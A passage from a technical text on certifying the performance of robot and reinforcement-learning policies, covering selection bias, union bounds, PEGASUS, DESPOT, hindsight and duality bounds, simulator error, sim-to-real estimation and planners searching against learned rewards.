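The robot's certificate depends on nobody having used the test rollouts to build or choose the policy. People often break this condition. For example, a training run may save a hundred versions of a neural network, called checkpoints. An engineer tries each one in the simulator, keeps the one with the highest average return and reports that average. A planner does much the same when it reports the highest value at the root of its tree.

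### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the tester compares several policies with values Vᵢ and observes the averages X̄ᵢ. Each average is correct in expectation. The highest average is at least as large as any particular one, so

E[ max X̄ᵢ ] ≥ max Vᵢ

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the expected value of a convex function, such as the maximum, is at least the function of the expected values. The policy with the highest score has a value of at most max Vᵢ, so on average its score is higher than its value, unless the best policy always scores highest.

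The effect can be large. If 100 policies each succeed half the time and each is tried 50 times, the best of them scores about 0.68 on average. Hoeffding's margin for 50 rollouts at 95% confidence is 0.173, so any policy with at least 34 successes gets a false lower bound, one above its true success rate of 0.5. This happens in only 0.8% of tests for a policy chosen in advance. It happens to the best scorer of the 100 in 54% of experiments, because the best scorer's bound is false whenever any policy's is. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is tighter and exceeds 0.5 from 32 successes, so it is false for the best scorer in 96% of experiments.

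Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the paper's simulation results but kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. If one of the 100 policies succeeded 90% of the time and the rest 50%, it would be chosen almost every time and its score would be nearly unbiased. But the tester doesn't know the true values, and neighboring checkpoints from one training run may well be about equally good.

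One remedy is to correct the estimates before comparing them. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates all the values together. In the example, the 100 scores vary about as much as they would by chance, so this analysis would lower the winner's estimate from 0.68 to nearly 0.5. The new estimate is better, but the analysis doesn't give a sound interval, because it depends on an assumption about how the values of such policies are distributed.

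### Fresh rollouts or a stricter bound

The simplest valid fix is to choose the winner and then test it again on new rollouts. The winner is fixed before those rollouts are run, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as usual. The alternative is a *union bound*, which divides the 5% error allowance among the policies in the same way as among repeated looks at the data. If each of the 100 bounds gets 0.05%, all of them hold together with at least 95% confidence, including the winner's, however the tester picked the winner.

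| Method | Winner's average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 50 rollouts, no correction | 0.68 | 0.173 | 0.507 (false) |
| Original 50 rollouts, union bound over 100 policies | 0.68 | 0.276 | 0.404 |
| 50 fresh rollouts | about 0.50 | 0.173 | about 0.33 |
| 1,000 fresh rollouts | about 0.50 | 0.039 | about 0.46 |

About 165 fresh rollouts would match the union bound on average. That is few compared with the 5,000 already used, so fresh rollouts are usually the better choice when simulations take little compute. But they cover only one attempt. A tester who keeps testing the runners-up until one passes is selecting again and has to divide the 5% among the attempts. The union bound needs no further rollouts, and because it covers every candidate, the tester can also pick the second-best policy if it is cheaper to run.

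The cost of the union bound grows slowly, because the number of policies appears only inside a logarithm. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014), in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, depend on this. Their program searches for good policies by drawing them at random. A single integer identifies a whole policy, since the program combines it with the history so far to seed the random number generator that picks the next action. The same integer always gives the same choices, and the program never has to store the policy as a table. To estimate M independent success rates to within ε, each policy needs

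N ≥ ln( 2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)) ) / 2ε²

rollouts. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 738 rollouts for one policy, 1,654 each for 100 policies and 3,496 each for a million. A union bound, which also works when the policies share rollouts, needs 1,659 each for 100 policies.

These bounds cover only the policies that the program drew, and the best of those may be far from optimal. Mohagheghi (2026), in *Upper Bound of Policies for Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, gives a chain of 50 states in which each wrong action halves the chance of reaching the goal. Of its 2⁴⁸ policies, only 49 make at most one mistake. Finding one of them with 90% confidence takes about 1.3 × 10¹³ random draws. So the upper end of the interval for the best drawn policy is not an upper bound on the optimal value, even when the interval is sound.

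A union bound also works for successive checkpoints of a training run, as long as each checkpoint gets new rollouts after it is saved. If training used the test rollouts, counting only the saved checkpoints is not enough, because the rollouts affected which of infinitely many possible networks training produced.

### Trajectories that every policy can reuse

With infinitely many policies, a union bound gives an infinite margin, and running separate rollouts for each policy would never finish. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) solved both problems for a restricted class of policies, such as all networks of a given shape.

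They start by comparing rollouts with the data in ordinary machine learning, where one labeled photograph can test every image classifier. A rollout can't be reused this way, because a different policy soon takes a different action, whose result the rollout doesn't contain. Their solution is the *trajectory tree*. The simulator tries every action once from the start state, then once from each resulting state, and so on down to the horizon. Any deterministic policy follows one path through this tree, and the rewards on that path are a fair sample of its return. With m independent trees, each policy in the class gets m independent returns.

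For a finite class Π, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give a number of trees of order

m ≈ (Vmax/ε)² × ( ln|Π| + ln(1/δ) )

With that many trees, all policies' averages are simultaneously within ε of their values with probability at least 1 − δ. When this holds, the policy π̂ with the highest average has a value within 2ε of the best in the class, since its average may be ε too high and the best policy's ε too low. The average for π̂ minus ε is also a valid lower bound on its value, without fresh rollouts.

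In the worked example for sparse sampling, with two actions, six steps and a tolerance of 0.5, 618 trees are enough for a class of one million policies at 95% confidence. Each tree takes 126 simulator calls, so the total is about 78,000, compared with 3.7 billion for separate rollouts and 10³⁶ for sparse sampling. One sample per action is enough here because the tester averages each policy's returns over all the trees before comparing policies. The guarantee is weaker than sparse sampling's, however, because the best policy in the class may be a poor one.

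For an infinite class, the proof counts behaviors instead of policies. Two policies can have different returns on a set of trees only if they choose differently at some node. With two actions, the number of different choice patterns depends on the class's *VC dimension* d, the largest number of histories on which its policies can produce every combination of actions. For policies that compare a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold, d equals the number of parameters. A thousand trees of depth 6 contain about 64,000 nodes and so 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, but a class with d = 10 can produce at most about 10⁴² of them. The logarithm of 10⁴² is only 97, so a union bound over patterns remains affordable. (The full proof takes an extra step, because the trees are themselves random.)

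The number of trees grows roughly in proportion to d and doesn't depend on the number of states, but the size of each tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the parts of the trees that the search uses. Evaluating one policy takes one path per tree, so parts that only bad policies would reach may never be built.

### PEGASUS: fixing the random numbers

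*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 2000) replaces the tree with a list of random numbers. A simulator normally calls a random number generator. *PEGASUS* requires a simulator that takes its random numbers as input, so that the same state, action and number always give the same next state. Most simulation programs need only a small change to allow this, but a physical test rig can't take its randomness as input.

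A *scenario* is a start state and one random number (or a few) for each step. The tester draws m scenarios once and runs every policy on the same ones. Each scenario determines what would happen under any sequence of actions, as a trajectory tree does, but takes only H numbers to store instead of about 2ᴴ nodes. With a finite set of actions, the guarantee has the same form as for trajectory trees. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average returns of all policies in the class are simultaneously within ε of their true values. The number of scenarios needed is polynomial in d, 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the exponential dependence on the horizon disappears. The average return also becomes a deterministic function of the policy's parameters, so standard optimization methods can be used to increase it.

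With infinitely many actions, a simple class of policies is no longer enough to guarantee accurate scores. Ng and Jordan prove this with a game in which every action has an even chance of earning +1 or −1, so every policy is worth 0. The simulator decides the outcome by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and each action loses on a different set of numbers covering half that range. The sets vary so much that for any finite list of scenarios, some action wins on all of them. The policy that always takes that action scores a perfect 1, however many scenarios are used. If the simulator instead made every action lose on numbers up to ½, the game would be the same, but all policies would get the same score, which would approach 0 as scenarios were added. The guarantee therefore depends on how the simulator is written, as well as on the task and the policies. For infinite action sets, Ng and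 Jordan add conditions on how complex and how smooth the simulator's response to states and random numbers can be.

In their main experiment, they trained ten policies to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away, using 30 scenarios, and then tested each policy on 50 rides. The policies' median distances ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 kilometers, against about 7 kilometers in earlier work, and the longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 kilometers. The general theorem would certify almost nothing with 30 scenarios. The test rides do support a meaningful bound, because 50 successes in 50 rides put a policy's chance of reaching the goal above 0.94 with 95% confidence.

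### DESPOT: charging for the size of the policy

A union bound can also give different policies different margins. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) does this in a planner for partially observed problems. The planner draws K scenarios from the current belief and builds one search tree containing every action but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. A policy in this tree specifies an action at some of the nodes and uses a simple default policy everywhere else. Its size |π| is the number of nodes where it specifies an action.

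Deep in the tree, a node may contain a single scenario. A policy can then fit its actions to the random numbers of that scenario, and its average becomes too high. Larger policies have more room to do this. With discount factor γ, depth D, |A| actions, |Z| possible observations and rewards between 0 and Rmax, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in the tree satisfies

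V(π) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) × V̂(π) − Rmax/((1 + α)(1 − γ)) × ( ln(4/δ) + |π| ln(KD|A||Z|) ) / (αK)

V̂(π) is the policy's average over the scenarios, and α is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. The product |π| ln(KD|A||Z|) is a penalty for the policy's size, derived from counting how many policies of that size exist. The policy that maximizes this bound is competitive with any small policy, so the planner finds a good policy if some small policy is nearly optimal. The number of scenarios required is then roughly proportional to that small policy's size.

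The bound is weak as a certificate. Ye and colleagues used K = 500 and D = 90 in their tests. Tag, a game in which a robot hunts a moving target, has 5 actions and 30 observations. Suppose a policy averages 0.9 on a scale where the highest possible return is 1. If the policy specifies a single action, the best choice of α gives a lower bound of 0.44 at 95% confidence. If it specifies seven or more, the bound is below zero. For a policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.85 from the same 500 scenarios.

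The planner takes only the form of its objective, V̂(π) − λ|π|, from the theorem, and λ is tuned on separate training runs. Some of its default policies, including the one for Tag, also violate the theorem's assumptions because they use all the scenarios at once. The search still works well. In Laser Tag, a version of Tag with about 1.5 million possible observations, it earned −8.45 on average, compared with −19.58 for POMCP. These averages come from running the planner through whole episodes, so they don't depend on the scores inside its tree.

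### An upper bound from hindsight

An estimate that is too high on average is a bad basis for a lower bound on a policy's value, but it can provide an upper bound on the optimal value. Suppose the planner may read a scenario's random numbers before it acts, and let u be the highest return it can then achieve. No policy can earn more than u in that scenario, so averaging over all scenarios gives

V* ≤ E[u]

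With hindsight, the delivery robot takes the lift when the lift is waiting and earns 0.96, and otherwise takes the corridor and earns 0.92. Its average reward is 0.94, but the true optimum is 0.92.

To estimate E[u], the tester draws independent scenarios, solves each one and averages the results. This average has no selection bias as an estimate of E[u], because the tester takes the maximum separately within each scenario and counts every scenario. Adding Hoeffding's margin gives a statistical upper bound on any policy's expected reward. If the tester knows that the corridor always takes 8 steps and no route takes fewer than 4, u lies between 0.92 and 0.96, and 1,000 scenarios give an upper bound of about 0.942. If the hospital then demands an average of 0.95, the tester can report with 95% confidence that no policy will reach it in this simulator, however long it is trained.

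Solving a scenario means finding the best sequence of actions when nothing is uncertain. This is much easier than the original problem but can still be hard. For small state spaces, Ye and colleagues work backwards over all states and time steps. For larger ones, they use quick estimates, which may fall below the true maximum. An estimate that is too low does little harm when it only guides a search, but it would invalidate the upper bound.

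The robot's planner with two simulated rides per route reported 0.93 on average. With one ride per route it would report 0.94, which is the hindsight value, and with four, 0.925. Planning against several scenarios together, without knowing which one will occur, brings the expected maximum down towards V*. Ye and colleagues make this point when comparing their planner with hindsight optimization, an older method that solves each scenario separately and averages the results. That method optimizes an upper bound on the value, whereas their planner plans for all K scenarios at once and converges to the optimal value as K grows.

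### Penalizing foresight

The hindsight bound is useless when foresight greatly increases the reward. In a game of guessing 50 coin tosses, with a reward of 1/50 for each correct guess, no policy has an expected reward above 0.5, but a player who knows the tosses in advance earns 1. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, name this as the main limitation of bounds based on perfect information.

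Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed a general remedy in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. They let the planner see the future but subtract a penalty for using it. The penalty must not lower the expected return of any policy that doesn't look ahead, so the best penalized return with foresight is still at least V* on average.

A standard way to build the penalty, described in *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020), starts from any estimate W of the value of each state. For rewards, the penalty at step t is

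zₜ = rₜ + W(sₜ₊₁) − E[ rₜ + W(s′) ]

where the expectation is over the random outcome of the action taken in the current state. The penalty is positive when the outcome is luckier than average and negative when it is unluckier. A policy without foresight can't favor the lucky outcomes, so its penalties average zero.

In the robot example, let W be the true value after the robot has chosen the lift, which is 0.96 if the lift is waiting and 0.84 if it is not. The expected value of W is 0.90, so the penalty for taking the lift is 0.06 if it is waiting and −0.06 if it is not.

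| Lift | Corridor's return | Lift's return | Best in hindsight | Lift after penalty | Best after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Not waiting | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The bound is now exact, and one scenario is enough to find it. This holds whenever W equals V*. Without discounting, the penalized reward at each step is then at most V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₊₁), and these differences add up to V*(s₀) over the whole run, whatever the random outcomes. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) extends the result to discounted tasks without a fixed end by treating the discount as a chance that the task stops at each step.

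In practice V* is unknown, but using an inaccurate W in its place only loosens the bound. If the tester believes that the lift ride is worth 0.93 when the lift is waiting and 0.89 when it is not, the penalties are ±0.02 and the bound is 0.93, halfway between the plain hindsight bound and the optimum. A learned value function can therefore serve as W without the accuracy guarantee that sparse sampling requires. However, the expectation in the penalty must be correct, which requires the transition probabilities or more simulation. The penalized returns can also fall outside the original range, so Hoeffding's inequality needs new limits.

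The planner also doesn't have to see the whole future. To value financial options, Brown and colleagues reveal only the future volatilities and interest rates, which leaves a problem that standard methods can solve. They report tight bounds for relatively little extra computation, both in this application and in managing inventory under changing demand. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) uses the same bounds in a planner to help the search ignore actions that cannot be optimal.

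## When the simulator or the reward is wrong

A bound computed from rollouts applies to the simulator that produced them and the reward function that scored them. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the model error. For the bound to hold in the hospital, the tester has to subtract an allowance for model error, which requires knowing how large that error can be.

### How small errors add up

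A standard measure of model error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a lift is waiting half the time under one distribution and a tenth of the time under another, the two are 0.4 apart. Suppose that the simulator has the right rewards, and that for every state and action its distribution of next states is within total variation distance e of the real one. The *simulation lemma* then limits the resulting error in a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work on exploration by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. It has a short proof, based on running the policy in the simulator and the real world side by side.

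1. Start a real run and a simulated run in the same state. If the policy chooses at random, give it the same random numbers in both, so that it takes the same action.
2. Draw the two next states together. By a standard fact, restated in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), two distributions at distance e allow a joint draw in which each state has its correct distribution and the two differ with probability e. The runs therefore stay together with probability at least 1 − e.
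3. Repeat this for H steps. The runs are still together at the end with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ.
4. Runs that never separate earn the same return. Runs that separate differ by at most the range of the return, b − a.

The two values therefore satisfy

| V_real − V_sim | ≤ (b − a) × ( 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ )

For e = 0.01 and H = 50, the right-hand side is about 0.39 of the range, so a simulator that is wrong by one percentage point per step would reduce the robot's certified lower bound from 0.86 to about 0.47.

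The allowance is smaller when rewards arrive evenly, because runs that separate late have few steps left in which their rewards can differ. For rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, Lobel and Parr's version limits the error to 10.5 out of a possible 50. This equals the mass that a search tree with 99% coverage leaves out over 50 steps, because both are calculated the same way. Older proofs effectively count the same misplaced probability again at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and e = 0.01, they allow an error of 99 on a scale of 100, while Lobel and Parr's bound is just under 50.

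No analysis can improve on this bound if e is all the tester knows. Lobel and Parr show this with a world that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a model of it that moves with probability e per step into a state that gives no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how people train simulators. The tester can also use knowledge of where the simulator is wrong. If only the lift's timing is in doubt, the runs can separate only once, with probability 0.4, and separation changes the return by 0.12. The error is then at most 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048, which is exactly the difference between the simulated value of 0.90 and the real value of 0.852.

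A policy that is optimal in the simulator can in reality fall short of the optimum by up to twice the allowance, because the same reasoning applies to both that policy and the truly optimal one.

### Finding out how large the error is

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) names domain knowledge and confidence intervals from real transitions as possible sources for a limit on e.

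Measuring e takes a lot of data. To keep the model error below 5% of the range over 50 steps, e has to be about 0.001. For an action with two possible outcomes, 1.8 million real trials are needed to establish this with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, and the tester needs such data for every state and action with a random outcome. Running the policy 738 times in the real hospital would be enough to estimate its value to within the same 5%. Measuring e makes sense mainly when many policies will share the simulator, or when the policy is too dangerous to try.

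Total variation can be useless when states are continuous. If a simulator predicts that the robot will stop after exactly 2.000 meters and it actually stops after 2.001, the two distributions don't overlap and e is 1, even if the extra millimeter has no effect on the delivery.

Some published guarantees do not account for errors in the simulator. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, trained a neural network to predict Atari games and sampled futures from it to check whether an action was safe. Their Hoeffding bound on the probability of a safety violation assumes that the network predicts the game perfectly, and they left a total variation bound on its errors to future work.

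### Planning for the worst model in a set

An MDP with a set of possible models, like the one CAR-MCTS plans for, is called a *robust MDP*. If the set contains the true model, a policy's robust value is a lower bound on its actual expected reward. CAR-MCTS needs an explicit model, but Shazman and colleagues' robust sparse sampling algorithm needs only a generative model.

Shazman and colleagues' planner builds the same tree as ordinary sparse sampling but averages the sampled values differently. They let the real distribution of next states differ from the simulated one by up to ρ in total variation, and assume the world contains a failure state, with value zero, that the agent can never leave. In the worst case, a probability of ρ moves from the most valuable next states to the failure state. The planner's formula is therefore equivalent to setting the highest fraction ρ of the sampled values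 to zero before averaging, as the DKW lower bound does with the highest returns. For example, ten simulated lift rides, five worth 0.96 and five worth 0.84, average 0.90. With ρ = 0.1, one of the 0.96s becomes 0 and the average falls to 0.804.

Shazman and colleagues prove that the planner's robust value is within any chosen ε of the best robust value, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states. In their formula, this number grows exponentially with the horizon, as it does for ordinary sparse sampling. The number of samples per action is also proportional to 1/ρ² (ignoring logarithms), so it is largest when the simulator is nearly right. This looks like a weakness of the proof, since with ρ = 0 the method is ordinary sparse sampling. For two actions, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the formula requires about 2.4 million samples per action.

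The experiments used far smaller settings, such as 50 samples per action and a depth of 3 on an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake grid. The agent actually moved in its chosen direction 40% of the time, but the planner's model overstated this probability by ρ next to the holes. The robust and ordinary planners earned almost the same at ρ = 0.1 (0.177 and 0.172), but the robust planner earned more at ρ = 0.2 (0.171 against 0.123) and at ρ = 0.6 (0.118 against 0.080). Ordinary sparse sampling with the correct model earned 0.249. Shazman and colleagues helped the robust planner by applying the pessimistic average only in the cells where the model was wrong, which users may not be able to identify. In a pole-balancing task, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the unmodeled noise was small.

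The certificate now depends on the assumption that the real world lies in the set. This is weaker than assuming that the simulator is right, but simulation cannot check either assumption. Shazman and colleagues list having to know ρ in advance as one of their method's limitations.

A set of models based on domain knowledge can be much smaller than one that allows any error up to ρ. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) study treatment for high blood pressure, where the main unknowns are a patient's future blood pressure and cholesterol. They build menus of treatments for doctor and patient to choose from at each visit. Any sequence of choices from the menus must stay within a fixed loss of the best treatment plan in every plausible model. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, about 11 days in full health, they certified menus with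 real alternatives for 93.6% of the 32 million adults who had more than one admissible treatment. When they built the menus without accounting for uncertainty in the forecasts, only 0.2% met the limit.

Comparing a policy with each model's own optimum is harder than checking it against a fixed requirement. If the uncertainties for different states and actions are independent, working backwards through the steps gives a policy's lowest value. But Song and Marrero prove that finding a model in which the loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard, even when the menu has only one action per state.

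### Measuring the gap between two models

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate the error from data as a function of the state and the control input, instead of assuming a radius. Their experiments compare a few simple equations of motion with a detailed, noisy simulator, which they assume is close to the real machine, so the experiments don't measure the gap to reality despite the paper's title.

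They cover the state space with a fine grid. At each grid point and for each input, they compute one step with the equations, run the same step 1,000 times in the simulator and compare the average result with the prediction. They then fit a function that is at least as large as all the observed differences. They add one margin to cover the states between grid points, based on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to the next, and another for the sampling error in the averages, using Chebyshev's inequality. Finally, they use a standard design tool to search for a controller that works for the equations plus any disturbance up to the resulting bound.

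In the main test, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target among obstacles. An earlier controller, based on a gap function that ignored the simulator's noise, crashed in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new one never crashed. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours, and Sangeerth and colleagues state a guarantee of 95.95%.

That figure depends on the variance and the rate of change of the dynamics, which are both estimated from data. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error at one grid point, but the controller relies on all of them, and the proof doesn't divide the error probability among them as a union bound would. The guarantee also covers only the average path, which can pass between two obstacles that individual runs hit. The 1,000 test runs are better evidence about crashes, since they put the crash rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence for that starting position in that simulator.

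### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

If the tester can afford a few real trials, there is no need to bound the simulator's error in advance. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the real trials to measure the error in the quantity that matters, the policy's average score. They draw situations at random from the conditions of use, simulate all of them, and run n of them on the real robot as well. In its simplest form, the estimate is

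average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs

The second term, called the *rectifier*, removes the simulator's bias. If simulated deliveries average 0.90 and real deliveries score 0.048 less on average than their simulated partners, the estimate is 0.852. The estimate's expected value is correct however bad the simulator is. Because all scores are bounded, the betting method for confidence sequences gives a sound interval from a finite number of trials. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends the idea so that the tester can stop after any real trial.

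A bad simulator only widens the interval. Simulation helps when the difference between paired scores varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above ½ for simulation to help. Lift rides would make poor pairs, because whether the real lift is waiting is unrelated to whether the simulated one is.

Badithela and colleagues tested two learned policies that pick up objects, each with 60 paired trials at 90% confidence.

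| Policy and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first test, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would have helped little, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely the tester can estimate the rectifier. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses a version of the method to test fine manipulation, notes the same lower limit on the interval's width.

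The guarantee requires that the extra simulated situations come from the same distribution as the real ones. The experiments only approximated this, using about 120 real objects (mostly toy kitchen items) and a separate library of more than 2,100 digital ones. A distribution shift between the two collections would bias the estimate, and the rectifier can't correct that bias.

A saving of a quarter is modest given the work of building a matching simulator, but this is the only one of the three approaches whose interval stays valid when the simulator's error is unknown. Robust planning and gap functions remain useful where trying an unproven policy could cause harm.

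### Policies tested inside learned world models

Building a conventional simulator for every kitchen and object is slow, so robotics groups increasingly test policies in *world models*, neural networks that generate the camera images a robot would see after each action. A person or another model watches the generated video and judges whether the task succeeded.

By late 2026, success rates in the best world models agree closely with real ones on average. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success rates over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations. That test was easier because the world model received recorded actions, while a policy under test would have to react to the generated images.

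A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't support a lower bound on the real rate. Adding ten percentage points to every policy's simulated success rate leaves the correlation unchanged but makes the bounds too high. The line that *ProWorld* fits to its results predicts a simulated success rate of about 10.5% for a policy that always fails in reality, and 18.4% when the training data contain no failures.

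The tendency to predict success is widespread. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful action sequences, ran them, and kept 484 that failed in one group of simulated tasks. A released world model gave 79% of these failures a value above 0.5, on a scale where higher values mean success is more likely. Further training on verified failures reduced that share to between 30% and 43%. In the run with the lowest figure, however, the share of successes that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a group of longer tasks, the extra training made almost no difference, and the model still could not tell successes from failures.

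Policy rankings can also be wrong. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the policy Octo scored above OpenVLA in some world models that generated video in only two sampling steps, the reverse of their real order. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that agreement with real results depends on which policies were tested, and that a new controller may reach unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the model. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models using 324,000 short generated segments chained into full episodes, and found that responding faithfully to the robot's actions over a long run matters more than producing realistic images.

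None of these results gives a value for e in the simulation lemma. A world model can still provide the simulated results for the paired method, which only requires them to correlate with the real ones. Badithela and colleagues suggest testing this as world models improve.

### Searching against a learned reward

Even a perfect simulator doesn't help if the reward is wrong. People often can't write a formula for doing a task well, so they compare pairs of recorded runs, and a neural network learns to score the preferred runs higher. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens when a planner searches for actions that score well on such a network.

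Their planner starts from a *cloned policy*, which imitates demonstrations. At each step it draws 256 random variations on the cloned policy's next 20 actions, scores each plan with the learned reward, and carries out the first action of a weighted average of the plans. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. At a low temperature, which Bakshi and Bose call hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the top plan. In the main tests the planner used the true dynamics, so it had no model error. The table shows average true returns.

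| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Hard search, true reward | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate slide, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

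With human labels, hard search cut the true return on the drawer task by 76% compared with the cloned policy. Search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. On Hopper, search lowered the return even with the true reward, because the robot often fell over after the 20-step plan ended. But on a window-opening task, search helped with every set of labels.

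The human labels were accurate by the usual standard. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeler could decide, and the network predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy. The failures came from 55 pairs the labeler had marked as too close to call. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they did so only for the decided pairs. A planner chooses among plans that are nearly alike, so it depends on the comparisons that people find difficult. In a recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

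### When a search can certify a gain

Bakshi and Bose also ask what a planner can guarantee when its scores contain errors. Take N proposed plans from one state. Without any search, each plan has an equal share of the weight. Search multiplies the share of plan i by wᵢ, and

s = √( average of (wᵢ − 1)² )

measures how far the weights have moved. It is 0 without search and √(N − 1) when a single plan gets all the weight. Let σ be the standard deviation of the network's error across the plans. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't count, since it changes no weights.

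The gain according to the network differs from the true gain by the average of (wᵢ − 1) times the error on plan i. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most σs, so

true gain ≥ learned gain − σs

The worst case occurs when the network overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight it receives. The same inequality limits the learned gain to τs, where τ is the standard deviation of the scores, so the guaranteed gain is at most (τ − σ)s. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, and the best choice is not to search. If they vary less, a moderate search guarantees a positive gain, with weights proportional to how far each plan's score exceeds a cutoff. A gain can be certified exactly when the learned scores correlate positively with the true returns across the planner's proposals.

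Hard search does worse as N grows because the top score's lead over the average increases slowly, while the possible error on the top plan increases like √N. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and σ = 0.5.

| Plans | Expected lead of the top score | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |
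| 10,000 | 3.9 | 50 | −46 |

When there are more plans, the network can badly overrate one of them without much effect on the overall spread of its errors, and a thorough search picks that plan. Fresh rollouts remove the selection bias caused by sampling noise but not this error, because the network gives the plan the same wrong score every time.

These are worst cases. Across 2,042 states, hard search gained more on average than the cautious rule in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return. Given the true σ, the cautious rule never lost. The theorem covers only the choice among plans at one state, so an episode can still go wrong for other reasons, such as events beyond the planning horizon.

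In practice σ is unknown, and it can't be inferred from accuracy on held-out labels. The network trained on 500 drawer labels predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. Bakshi and Bose therefore rank 100 pairs of those proposals and estimate the correlation from them. With rankings by true return, the calibrated planner kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. When the person who had labeled the training data also ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the rankings had the same blind spots as the training labels. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. These were small experiments on simulated robots, with two human labelers and mostly 10 runs per setting.

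A certificate based on the learned reward may or may not reveal the problem. On the drawer task with human labels, the network's score for the episodes the robot carried out fell along with the true return, so rollouts of the finished planner would have revealed the problem. With synthetic labels, the score rose sharply while the true return fell, so a sound lower bound on the learned reward would have risen too.

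The paired method also helps here, since statisticians developed it to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. The tester scores every run with the learned reward, has people judge the real outcome in a random subset, and corrects the average score by the average difference between the two ratings in that subset. The interval then covers the outcome people care about, provided they judge finished runs correctly.

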